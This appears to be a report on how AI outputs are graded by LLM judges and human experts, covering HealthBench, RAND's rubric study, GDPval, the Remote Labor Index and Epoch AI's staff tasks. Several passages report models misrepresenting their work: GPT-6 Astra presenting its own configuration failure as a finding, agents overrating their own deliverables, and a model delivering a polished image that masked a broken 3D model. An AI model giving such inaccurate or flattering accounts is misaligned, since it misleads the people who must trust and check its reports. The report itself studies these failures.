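Med Evidence Bench has the highest agreement, but the comparison slightly favours the judge. Zhao and colleagues compared the judge with the majority vote of three physicians, but compared each physician with the other two, using a fourth to settle disagreements. The majority vote of three is the less noisy standard. All the replies came from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the check could not show whether the judge favours some models over others.

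### Do the criteria describe good advice?

A judge could apply every criterion perfectly and still produce misleading scores if the criteria were wrong. A high macro-F1 does not rule this out, because the judge and the physicians use the same criteria.

*GAPS* (2025), a rival benchmark that generates its criteria from clinical guidelines, argues that HealthBench's physicians chose and weighted their criteria without clearly explaining each choice, and that nothing links the criteria to medical evidence. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether a criterion worth 8 points reflects a guideline or one physician's habit.

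Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, go further and object to treating expert opinion as the truth at all when data exist on what happened to real patients after treatment. They compare medical AI with medicine before the 1990s, when doctors relied heavily on individual experts' opinions and researchers often measured blood values instead of deaths. They also have reservations about guidelines, because these summarise the evidence coarsely and can hide uncertainty. They add that if experts are the standard, it is hard to recognise a model that gives better advice than any expert.

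Neither criticism shows that most of the criteria are wrong. But even a few wrong or outdated ones matter more as models improve, because a model could lose points for following the latest guideline.

Zhao and colleagues offer a partial remedy by linking each medical criterion to a passage in a guideline or textbook, so they can find the affected criteria when a guideline changes. But the links also led to many criteria that require a reply to name its source, usually a Chinese guideline, although the models were not told to do this. A reply could therefore reach the right conclusion about a patient and still lose points for not naming the source. The average score on these criteria was only 0.165.

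Physicians' own scores are another reason for caution. In the original HealthBench, replies that physicians wrote without AI scored 0.13, while the models of April 2025 scored 0.49. In ClinConsensus, physicians from leading Chinese hospitals wrote replies to 285 cases and met only about 10 of the 30 criteria on average. Physicians may leave out things patients need, or the criteria may list everything a reply could usefully include, while a busy physician sensibly writes less. If the second explanation is right, these tests reward thoroughness more than good judgment.

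Length affects scores. Zhao and colleagues told two models to answer the same questions concisely, normally or in detail, and scores rose by about 0.058 for every 1,000 extra characters. Some of the added text was presumably useful, but padding lowers a score only if a physician wrote a criterion against it.

Adding up points also lets good advice offset dangerous advice. The invented reply about warfarin scored 0.35, although a patient who followed its last sentence could have a stroke. Zhao and colleagues give a reply no points if it makes any of the safety-critical errors on their list. Zheng, Li and colleagues address a different problem, that a reply can collect scattered points without covering the essentials. Their main score gives no credit to a reply that meets fewer than 10 of the 30 criteria, and a reply that meets 15 gets 6/21, or 29%, instead of 50%. This rule lowered GPT-5.2's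 score from 52.1% to 32.9%. But they weight all criteria equally and leave penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports a later comparison that does not depend on criteria for each question. Physicians wrote replies to representative conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians compared these with models' replies, reviewing 3,500 replies in all, and rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians on every quality it assessed, including accuracy, communication and completeness. This suggests that the models' lead over physicians does not come only from HealthBench's checklists. The comparison does not resolve Kaul and Khurshid's objection, because the panel's ratings are still expert opinion. It also does not show that patients would act on the advice correctly, which people in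 the UK trial in the first section often failed to do.

### HealthBench Professional and current scores

OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, a later version of the test, in April 2026. It covers three kinds of work that clinicians use ChatGPT for: consulting it about a patient's care, writing documents and doing medical research. According to the abstract in Wizwand's *HealthBench Professional*, at least three physicians wrote and reviewed the criteria for each example over three phases. That should remove some of the individual physicians' habits that *GAPS* criticized. The scoring deducts 1.47 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, so a 3,000-character reply loses about 3 points.

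The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports the scores at its release:

| Who wrote the replies | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians with unlimited time and web access | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 |

About a third of the examples came from physicians who were trying to expose weaknesses in the models, and OpenAI over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. A score of 48 therefore does not mean that half of ordinary replies are bad. Selecting examples this way also probably puts the models at a disadvantage in the comparison with physicians, since nobody searched for questions that physicians get wrong.

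Comparisons between developers are harder to interpret. OpenAI selected examples that were difficult for its own models, which should lower those models' scores most. But OpenAI uses a network of more than 260 physicians both to write criteria and to improve ChatGPT's replies, so its models may have learned what these physicians prefer.

By the summer of 2026, LLM Reference's *HealthBench Professional* listed only three models, led by GPT-5.6 Sol with 60.5. Adding a newer model to such a list requires using the same judge as the published results. In February 2026, Inspect Evals re-ran 250 conversations from HealthBench Hard with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.205, compared with 0.02 in OpenAI's paper, and moved slightly ahead of OpenAI's o1. Sampling error is too small to explain that gap, so the change of judge is probably the main cause. Yet Inspect Evals had tried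 three judges on the physician check, including GPT-4o mini, and found no significant difference between them.

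## Essays and biology questions: five ways to instruct a judge

HealthBench's judge applies criteria one at a time, but an evaluator could also show a judge the whole rubric at once, or have a model improve the rubric first. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, compared five methods. The simplest, giving the judge the experts' rubric in one prompt, was usually at least as good as the others.

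### The graded outputs

The study used four collections of outputs that people had already graded:

- **Essays.** School students aged about 11 to 18 wrote 235 persuasive essays, part of a collection known as PERSUADE. Two or three experts gave each essay one overall grade from 1 to 6, using a rubric that covers argument, evidence, organisation and language.
- **Biology questions.** Mistral 7B, a small model, answered 48 questions about laboratory techniques (BioTAQ). Each question has a list of 1 to 22 things that a good answer should contain. Three biologists with doctorates gave a point for each one present, and the researchers averaged their totals.
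- **DNA orders.** AI agents made 70 attempts to order a DNA sequence through a supplier's software (TwistDNA). A biologist graded each attempt from 0 to 6.
- **Harmful requests.** Three people decided whether each of 596 responses complied with a harmful request (HarmBench). Adding up their votes gives a score from 0 to 3.

The judges were GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, the mini versions of both, and Claude 3.5 Haiku. All are now old, and none is a reasoning model.

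### The five methods

1. **Single rubric.** The judge sees the task, the output and the experts' whole rubric, and gives a score in one step.
2. **Rewritten rubric.** A model first rewrites the rubric, adding decision rules, examples and an expert persona. For the essays it invented a Dr. Elena Vargas, who rates five qualities and then follows rules to reach an overall grade.
3. **List of items.** The judge checks one item at a time and a program adds up the points. The researchers used this for the biology questions and the DNA orders.
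4. **Criteria tree.** A model splits the rubric into criteria and smaller subcriteria. The judge scores each subcriterion, and a program takes a weighted average. The researchers used this for the essays and the harmful requests.
5. **Prompt optimisation.** A program called DSPy tries many versions of the instructions and keeps the one with the lowest error on practice examples.

The criteria tree also needed training examples to set its weights. To avoid using up expert grades, the researchers had GPT-4.1 write outputs meant to earn particular scores. They kept an output only if a second model, o4-mini, gave it the intended score, and a person then corrected any wrong labels.

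### Normalised mean absolute error

Dev and colleagues measured how far each judge's scores were from the experts' scores, as a share of the scale:

normalised mean absolute error = average size of the errors / (highest possible score − lowest possible score)

Suppose experts give three essays grades of 2, 4 and 5, and a judge gives them 3, 4 and 3. The errors are 1, 0 and 2 points, so the average error is 1 point. The scale from 1 to 6 spans 5 points, so the normalised error is 1/5, or 0.20.

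The table shows this error averaged over the five judges. Lower is better.

| Method | Essays | Biology questions | DNA orders | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 0.129 | 0.168 | 0.058 | 0.119 |
| Rewritten rubric | 0.135 | 0.182 | 0.117 | 0.454 |
| List of items | – | 0.146 | 0.092 | – |
| Criteria tree | 0.156 | – | – | 0.257 |
| Prompt optimisation | 0.258 | 0.215 | 0.190 | 0.205 |

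On the essays, scores given with the single rubric were off by about two thirds of a grade, and the rewritten rubric did almost as well. On the biology questions, the list of items had the lowest average error because it helped the weaker judges. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 0.263 to 0.155. GPT-4.1's error was slightly lower with the whole list in one prompt (0.120) than with one item at a time (0.144), but that difference could be due to chance.

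The study's best-known result, a cut in error of 9 to 25 percentage points credited to the single rubric, comes from comparing the five judges with weaker baseline models on the DNA orders and harmful requests. On the harmful requests, the baseline was Prometheus, an open model trained specifically to grade, and its error was 0.346. The baseline models used the single rubric too, so the 9 to 25 points show the benefit of a better judge model, while the evidence for the single rubric as a method is the comparison of methods in the table.

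A low error can also be misleading. If every essay deserved a 3 or a 4, a judge that gave them all 3.5 would have an error of 0.10 without telling good essays from bad ones. RAND's tables don't include a constant-score judge for comparison.

### Non-expert graders and cost

Dev and colleagues also compared GPT-4.1, using the single rubric, with people without expertise in the subject. Three administrative assistants each graded 47 essays after a short training exercise. GPT-4.1's error was about 3 points lower than theirs, a statistically significant difference. Three research assistants who had taken at most introductory college biology graded all 48 biology answers. GPT-4.1's error was 5.3 points lower than theirs in the simplest analysis. After the researchers allowed for differences between graders, the gap shrank to 1.5 points and was no longer statistically significant.

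With three people per task, one unusually good or careless grader could change the result. The researchers calculated that their samples were large enough to reliably detect differences of about 3.5 points or more on the essays and 8 or more on the biology questions. Their most cautious estimates of the actual differences were smaller than this.

The difference in cost is much clearer. Grading 47 essays took a person five hours and cost $300, while GPT-4.1 took 10 seconds and cost about $0.19. The assistants earned $60 an hour, but even at the rates of a crowdsourcing site, people would have cost about 400 times as much as GPT-4.1. These figures leave out the cost of the expert grades that an evaluator needs to check how well the judge grades.

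### Why more structure can hurt

Dev and colleagues suggest that the prompt optimiser learned the quirks of its artificial practice examples. The optimised essay prompt they published also uses the wrong scale. It asks for a grade from 1 to 4, although the experts graded from 1 to 6, so a judge that follows it will be at least two points too low on every essay that deserves a 6.

Other failures also look like faults in particular prompts. With the rewritten rubric for harmful requests, four of the five judges had almost identical errors (0.436 or 0.437), probably because the prompt made them give nearly every response the same score. Trying the prompt on a few responses would have revealed this.

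The criteria tree for the essays has more serious problems. One subcriterion rewards evidence "from source texts", but the experts' rubric does not include this, and the non-expert graders were told that students did not need any source text. So the model that wrote the tree added a requirement, and the human reviewer left it in.

The tree also takes a weighted average of scores, which the experts' rubric does not. Under that rubric, an essay can get a 2 for a single serious weakness, such as language errors that obscure its meaning. The tree's weights, tuned on 85 artificial essays, are 0.49 for structure, 0.28 for critical thinking, 0.15 for evidence and 0.08 for language. An essay that scores 2 on language and 5 on everything else therefore gets about 4.8.

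The artificial essays were also easier to grade. With GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, trees of various shapes had errors between 0.07 and 0.11 on the artificial essays, compared with 0.142 on the students' essays.

Other studies also found that extra detail often adds little. In *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring*, Yoshida (2025) had four models grade 12,100 essays by learners of English with a 375-word rubric, a 78-word summary of it, or no rubric. Three models did better with a rubric, but the long version was barely better than the short one. The fourth, Gemini 1.5 Flash, became more generous and less accurate as the rubric grew longer. Agreement with experts was about 0.6 on a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more, while experts typically reach 0.8 to 0.9 with one another.

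Rubin and Grissom (2026) found the opposite in a test of how well future school principals could choose teachers. More detailed prompts made the models' scores more consistent, and the scores agreed well with trained people's scores. Detail may help more when a task depends on knowledge the judge would not otherwise apply.

### Who writes the criteria

Differences in who wrote and weighted the criteria may explain why RAND's results seem to conflict with HealthBench's. HealthBench's judge applied small criteria about as reliably as physicians did, but physicians had written those criteria and set their points. In RAND's study, the biology lists are the closest equivalent, since experts wrote the items and each counts for one point. Checking those items one by one did no clear harm. The essay tree did worse, but a model wrote its criteria and an algorithm set their weights.

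*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether it matters who writes the rubric. Judges chose the better response in each of 1,147 pairs. They worked without a rubric, with one they had written themselves, or with one that people had written from the request alone. The table shows how often four of the judges made the same choice as people.

| Judge | No rubric | Judge's own rubric | Human rubric |
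|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |

The researchers deliberately chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs.

One request asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" but gave no interest rate. The human rubric rewarded a response that asked for the rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so the judge preferred a response that had assumed 3%. Writing more criteria did not fix such mistakes. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with two human criteria per request, but stayed around 57% however many rubrics it generated for itself.

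A model-written rubric can be worse than none. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* reports that carelessly generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench from 55.6% to 42.9%. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) used model-written checklists only where a judge's verdicts were inconsistent. When the judge compared pairs of outputs, this significantly improved 20 of 48 combinations of judge and checklist method. It significantly improved none of them when the judge scored single outputs, as RAND's judges did.

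Judges can still reach wrong verdicts when the criteria are good. Some of the remaining errors in RubricBench occurred because judges treated essential requirements as optional. In one case, a judge recognised that a response lacked the complete code the rubric required but chose it anyway for its better explanation. An evaluator can avoid this by having the judge decide each criterion separately and using a program to combine the results, automatically failing any response that misses an essential criterion. *RubricEval* (2026) found that judges were more accurate when they decided one criterion at a time than when they assessed a whole checklist at once.

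Splitting criteria into separate items works best when they have clear answers. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), judges agreed with experts 78–84% of the time on whether a research plan addressed its requirements, but only 50–66% on whether it would be clear how to carry out the plan. "Mentions a control group" is therefore a safer item to split off than "is well organised".

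### Choosing a grading scale

The grading scale also matters. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models score the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The items came from six benchmarks, including MT-Bench and SummEval, and graders could give fractional scores on every scale.

The study's main measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the outputs:

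ICC = variance between outputs / (variance between outputs + variance between graders + leftover variance)

The experts graded the three essays 2, 4 and 5. If a second judge gives them 3, 5 and 6, the variance between essays is 2.33. The variance between graders is 0.5 because the judge is always one point higher, and there is no residual variance. The ICC is therefore 2.33/2.83, or 0.82. The first judge, which gave 3, 4 and 3, has the same normalised error of 0.20 but an ICC of only 0.17. Unlike the second judge, it does not rank the essays in the experts' order.

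This version of the ICC measures absolute agreement. Another version measures consistency and ignores constant differences between graders, so it would give the second judge a perfect 1. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) recommends calculating both, because a consistency score higher than the agreement score shows that one grader is systematically harsher. *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* quotes a common guideline in which an ICC below 0.5 is poor, 0.5 to 0.75 is moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 is good and anything higher is excellent.

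Li and colleagues compared the students' average score for each item with the models' average. The table shows the ICC for all 150 items and for the two benchmarks closest to the tasks in earlier sections.

| Scale | All items | MT-Bench answers | SummEval summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 0.517 | 0.582 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 0.570 | 0.463 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 0.470 | 0.567 |

The 0-to-5 scale did best overall and on four of the six benchmarks, but its lead over the 0-to-100 scale was small. Each benchmark contributed only 25 items, so the differences within a single benchmark are uncertain.

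The type of task affected the ICC far more than the scale did. On the 0 to 5 scale, the ICC was 0.905 for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, but not much above 0.5 for chat answers and summaries. Pooling the benchmarks hides this difference, because mixing very different items increases the variance between outputs and so raises the ICC.

The students switched scales whenever the models did, so the study does not show which scale a judge should use when experts have already graded on another. For RAND's essays, the obvious choice is the experts' scale of 1 to 6, which comes with a description of each grade. Changing the scale partway through an evaluation is also risky. When the same model scored the same MT-Bench answers on all three scales, the average ICC between scales was only 0.74, even after the researchers converted the scores to a common range.

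## Paid professional work: GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and Epoch AI's tasks

The non-expert graders in RAND's study needed about six minutes per essay, but grading a finished piece of professional work, such as a set of architect's drawings, can take more than an hour and may require specialist software. Three recent projects tested models on such work and had people grade the results. Two also built an LLM judge to save time. One judge's verdicts were fairly close to the experts', while the other judge accepted more than twice as much of the newest models' work as people did.

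### GDPval's tasks and graders

GDPval is OpenAI's test of professional work done on a computer. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including nurses, lawyers, film editors and industrial engineers (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. Each task has a request, usually with files attached, and a deliverable, which is the document, spreadsheet, video or other product the professional made in response. Each task takes a professional about seven hours on average.

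A 2026 conference poster by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues includes a task for a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii, where new members can stay on the property while they buy or build a house there. The concierge has to turn notes and screenshots into a branded PDF that shows colleagues how to book these stays. A program could check that the PDF contains every screenshot, but not whether a new colleague would find it easy to follow.

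OpenAI recruited more experts from each occupation to grade the models' work on 220 of the tasks, five per occupation. A grader received the request, the files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, then ranked the deliverables and explained the ranking in writing. A comparison took over an hour on average, and 109 minutes when the grader was new to the task. Each model attempted every task three times and three experts graded each attempt, which makes 1,980 verdicts per model, or about a year of full-time work for one person at an hour per verdict.

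The comparisons were not perfectly blind. The researchers removed model names from the files but did not change the content. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. A grader who recognised these habits could have let their opinion of AI affect the ranking.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models in the 2025 paper. Experts rated its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. The 2026 poster reports roughly 74% for the best model at that time.

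### What a win or a loss means

A pairwise verdict doesn't show whether either deliverable was usable, so Patwardhan and colleagues took tasks that GPT-5 had lost and asked other experts how bad its work was. In about 29% of ratings, the experts judged the work unfit for use, including about 3% in which they judged it catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. In another 23%, they disagreed with the original verdict and thought GPT-5's work was better than the professional's. In the rest, just under half, they found the work acceptable but the professional's stronger. A client might therefore have been content with many of the deliverables that count as losses.

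A win can also be misleading, because each task has only one professional's deliverable to compare against, and that deliverable may have been poor.

A single verdict also combines different qualities. Claude did especially well on appearance, such as slide layout, and GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, including stray black squares in more than half of the PDFs it produced. When the researchers told GPT-5 to convert its files to images and check them before submitting, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points, though its calculations had not necessarily improved. The researchers could find the cause of the losses because the graders had explained their verdicts in writing, and votes alone would not have shown it.

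Assessing the work is expensive for users as well as for researchers. GPT-5 produced a deliverable about 90 times faster than a professional, who needed 404 minutes on average. But suppose a professional spends 109 minutes checking GPT-5's work and redoes the task whenever the work is not better than their own, which on OpenAI's figures happens 61% of the time. The expected time per task, in minutes, is:

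4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360

That is only 1.12 times faster than doing the task without AI. With GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of comparisons, the professional would lose time. The calculation doesn't account for what happens if the professional misses a serious error.

### How closely GDPval's judge agreed with experts

OpenAI also trained an experimental LLM judge, built on GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, to make the same comparisons. Each verdict becomes a score: 1 if the grader prefers the model's deliverable, 0 if the grader prefers the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement is then:

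agreement = average of (1 − |expert's score − judge's score|)

Two identical verdicts count as 1 and two opposite verdicts as 0. If one grader calls a tie and the other has a preference, the pair counts as 0.5. Patwardhan and colleagues used the same formula for pairs of experts. Agreement was 65.7% between the judge and experts, and 70.8% between experts.

The 5-point gap that the paper reports between the judge and the experts looks small partly because guessing would also produce a good deal of agreement. If there were no ties and graders chose each side half the time, chance agreement would be 50%. The experts would then be 20.8 points above chance and the judge 15.7 points, or about three quarters as much. On the kappa scale, the experts would score about 0.42 and the judge about 0.31.

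Ties raise the baseline slightly. Suppose two graders guess, each calling a tie with probability t and otherwise choosing either side equally often. Their expected agreement is:

chance agreement = 0.5 + t²/2

If a fifth of verdicts are ties, chance agreement is 52% and the judge achieves 73% of the experts' agreement beyond chance. If a third are ties, chance agreement is nearly 56% and the judge achieves about two thirds. The half credit for ties can also reward an indecisive judge. If experts called a tie in a fifth of comparisons, a judge that always called a tie would score 60% without examining any of the work.

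Lopsided results raise the baseline more. GPT-4o's work beat the professional's so rarely that a judge could agree with experts up to 87.5% of the time by always choosing the professional's. This helps explain why agreement was highest for the weakest models, both between experts and between experts and the judge. The 65.7% and 70.8% averages include weak models, so the real baseline was probably above 50%, and "three quarters" probably overstates the judge's performance.

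A chance-corrected statistic would have dealt with this. Patwardhan and colleagues considered kappa and Krippendorff's alpha less suitable because their three scores are ordered. But alpha can account for the order by treating a tie as halfway between the two preferences.

### Where the judge was weakest

The judge agreed less with experts when it graded the stronger OpenAI models. For other developers' models, its agreement with experts was closer to the experts' agreement with each other. The researchers link this to self-preference, which is plausible for a judge built on GPT-5. But the judge would also disagree with experts if it were too harsh on OpenAI's work. Comparing the win rates that the judge and the experts gave each model would show whether the judge was too generous or too harsh.

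The researchers also excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the judge could not grade them reliably. It had no internet access, processed sounds other than speech poorly, and could run only Python. Some fonts looked different in its software than they would on a client's computer.

Leaving out these 12 tasks hardly affects the average. If the judge had guessed on all of them, with a 50% chance of agreement, its overall agreement rate would have been about 65%. But three of the 12 were software development tasks, and the set contains only five tasks for each occupation, so the judge can assess a model's software development work on only two tasks.

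OpenAI still recommends comparison by humans as the main method. A judge that is wrong fairly often can help a developer check whether a change improved a model, as long as the same errors affect both versions. It is less suitable for comparing OpenAI's models with Anthropic's, because its errors seem to depend on which company developed the model.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index consists of projects that freelancers had already completed for pay. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the index has 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total. The projects include product design, architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. In one, a client wants a 3D model and realistic images of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. In another, a tree-care company wants a one-minute animated advertisement that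 matches a recorded voiceover.

For the Remote Labor Index, human evaluators compare each AI deliverable with the freelancer's and decide whether a paying client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. The Center for AI Safety's July 2026 update, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, reports that the best rate had risen from 2.5% at launch to 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Scale Labs, which developed the index with the Center for AI Safety, runs the human evaluations.

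The Center for AI Safety also built an LLM judge, an agent that opened both deliverables in real applications, inspected them as a client might, and decided whether to accept the AI's work. The researchers tuned it on four older models: Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Manus 1.6 Max. People had accepted 3.3% of these models' deliverables, so the researchers adjusted a single threshold for all the models until the judge accepted about 3% too. They then tried the judge on two newer models. The table converts the researchers' percentages into numbers of projects.

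| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models together | about 32 of 960 (3.3%) | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 of 240 (6.25%) | 43 of 240 (17.9%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 of 240 (8.33%) | 45 of 240 (18.8%) |

The judge accepted 2.9 times as many of GPT-5.5's deliverables as people did, and 2.3 times as many of Opus 4.8's. Other reasonable thresholds gave similar overestimates.

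### Why one threshold did not transfer

The researchers set the threshold for how good a deliverable must seem before the judge accepts it, choosing one that made the judge's total match the human total on the older models. The judge could still have accepted different deliverables than people did. For example, it could have rejected ten that people accepted and accepted ten others that people rejected.

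Such errors balance only for a particular mix of good and bad work. Suppose the judge accepts 60% of good deliverables and 1.4% of bad ones. With 3.3% good work, as among the older models, its acceptance rate is:

0.60 × 3.3% + 0.014 × 96.7% ≈ 3.3%

The total is exactly right even though the judge misses 40% of the good work. For GPT-5.5, whose work is good 6.25% of the time, the same judge would accept about 5.1%, which is slightly too low.

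The real judge accepted far too many of GPT-5.5's deliverables, so the change in the mix of good and bad work cannot explain its failure. It must have become worse at recognising bad work. Even if it accepted all 15 of GPT-5.5's good deliverables, it also accepted 28 of the 225 bad ones, or 12%. That is at least triple its error rate on the older models' bad deliverables, which was at most about 3.4%, assuming everything it accepted was bad.

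This is probably because newer models' failures look better. An older model might deliver an advertisement with a missing scene, which is easy to notice, while a newer one might deliver every scene with smooth animation but subtler faults. If the judge gave the incomplete advertisement 50 points and the polished but unacceptable one 85, a threshold of 80 would reject the first but wrongly accept the second. Raising the threshold to 90 might also reject good work.

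The setup used for the newer models may have made this worse. The Center for AI Safety gave them a critic, a separate AI agent that opened the files, took screenshots and sent the work back for revision until it approved the work or the budget ran out. This improved the results, but it would also have removed many of the faults that an AI agent can see. An LLM judge would then find few faults in the finished work, even where a person would object to it. This is similar to choosing translations with an automatic metric and then grading them with the same metric. The Center for AI Safety does not test this explanation, but could do so by running the judge on work produced without the critic.

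The judge's ranking of the models still agreed well with the human ranking, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90. The Center for AI Safety concludes that an automated grader can track relative progress but cannot replace people for measuring absolute ability. But even the ranking was a fairly easy test, because the newer models were clearly better than the older ones. A gap that large can produce a high correlation by itself, as the very bad translation system did in the BLEU example. The judge put the two newer models in the right order by a margin of only two projects out of 240.

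People who want an accurate pass rate for a new model therefore need some human verdicts on that model's own work. A later section explains how to use those verdicts to correct a judge's pass rate.

### Inspecting work takes the skills being tested

In one architecture project, a client supplied a scanned plan, photos and measurements, and wanted a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive bathroom image made with an image generator, but its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. To catch the fake, a grader has to open the 3D project and compare its shapes with the picture.

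Inspecting a 3D model requires operating professional design software, and the Center for AI Safety considers such computer skills among current agents' weakest. A judge that cannot use the software will look at the image and accept it. Similarly, the earlier studies of specialist questions found that judges without a reference answer did badly on questions they could not answer themselves. Here the judge had the freelancer's deliverable as a reference, but a reference does not help a judge that cannot inspect the model it is evaluating.

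Some faults take no special skill to find. For example, people who can't animate can still notice that an animation is out of step with its voiceover. An automated judge could check for such faults, while people check the files that need specialist software. This would save the most human time on projects where the client wants only the visible result, and the least in fields such as architecture, where someone else has to build from the files.

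Human evaluators can miss hidden faults too. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* describes raters inspecting output files in a web viewer, which may show less than the program that produced them. The Center for AI Safety also describes its graders only as human evaluators. GDPval's graders had to come from the task's occupation, so it is more reasonable to treat their verdicts as expert labels. Graders without such expertise may still suit the Remote Labor Index, because it is meant to measure what clients would accept, and a client who commissions a ring is usually not a jeweller.

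### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested models on the work of its own staff. In its October test, six models attempted 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of new research. Each model received a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. Each model had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

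Staff then graded the results by hand, using a rubric based on the standard they set for employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, averaging 65% each.

Hong and colleagues stress that 65% is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it. The models may also have met the easier criteria and missed the hard ones. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A report like that could meet many criteria for structure and clarity even though its main conclusion was wrong, and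 a grader who didn't check the experiment's settings might not notice the error.

The models did better on well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgment. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its charts and asked for a graphic in the same style. The model crammed in too much information, while an Epoch designer given the same task made a simple chart. The difference is obvious when the two are side by side, but it would be hard to write a criterion in advance that rejects the model's chart and allows every good one.

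### Why GDPval and Epoch gave such different results

The best model in GDPval's 2026 poster matched or beat professionals about three quarters of the time, while Epoch found that no model in October could reliably meet the standard for an employee. Both results can be right because the graders judge different things. On GDPval, a model gets credit if its work is as good as one professional's, even if both have faults. Epoch's graders judge whether the work fully meets a standard that does not depend on what another person produced.

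GDPval's requests also contained nearly all the information the models needed. Graders considered 89% of the requests well specified. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the requests to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find particular data, GPT-5's results got worse. In Epoch AI's tasks, models had to find more of the context themselves, as an employee would.

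Epoch also drops tasks that models can now do. It removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and staff now partly automate that step. The average score covers only work that AI has not taken over, so it could stay at 65% for a year while models took over more of Epoch's work.

### The November results

Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard. The six included the two models at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score.

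Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that one of the six, Claude Fable 5.2, had set a record of 174 on the index. In October, GPT-6 Astra was 3 points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the index, but the two tied on Epoch's tasks.

Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks often consist of tasks that are easy to grade, which may be why high scores do not carry over to paid work. A model can excel at those tasks and still lack the judgment that other work requires.

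The October tie is also imprecise, because Epoch used only 11 tasks. If they count equally, each is worth about 9 points of the average. Each model also had only one attempt per task, so an unlucky run could lower its score noticeably. GDPval reduced this problem by giving each model three attempts per task and having three graders judge each attempt, which took about 2,000 expert hours per model.

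The Center for AI Safety noticed in its freelance projects that agents tended to overrate their own deliverables, so it added the separate critic. If Epoch had let the models grade themselves, it would probably have gotten higher scores and missed many of the faults. Grading by hand avoids this, but it costs more and takes time from the same staff whose work the models are supposed to do.

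## Teaching feedback and fiction: where experts disagree with one another

Epoch AI's staff graded models' work against a shared standard, but two English teachers who comment on the same essay may not have one. One might ask for better evidence and the other for a clearer structure, and both comments could help the student. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model comments as teachers do must also find out how much the teachers differ from one another.

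### The odd one out of three

Experts find it hard to score the similarity of two comments from 0 to 100 because a score such as 60 has no fixed meaning. In *IDEAlign*, Nam, Langlois and colleagues (2026) gave them an easier task. An expert reads three comments on the same piece of student work and picks the one whose ideas differ most from the others, ignoring tone, length and style.

Suppose an essay argues that schools should start later, and three teachers comment on it:

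- **A:** "Please cite a source for the claim about sleep, and begin the paragraph with its main point."
- **B:** "Says who? Show me some proof!"
- **C:** "Please correct the commas in the second paragraph."

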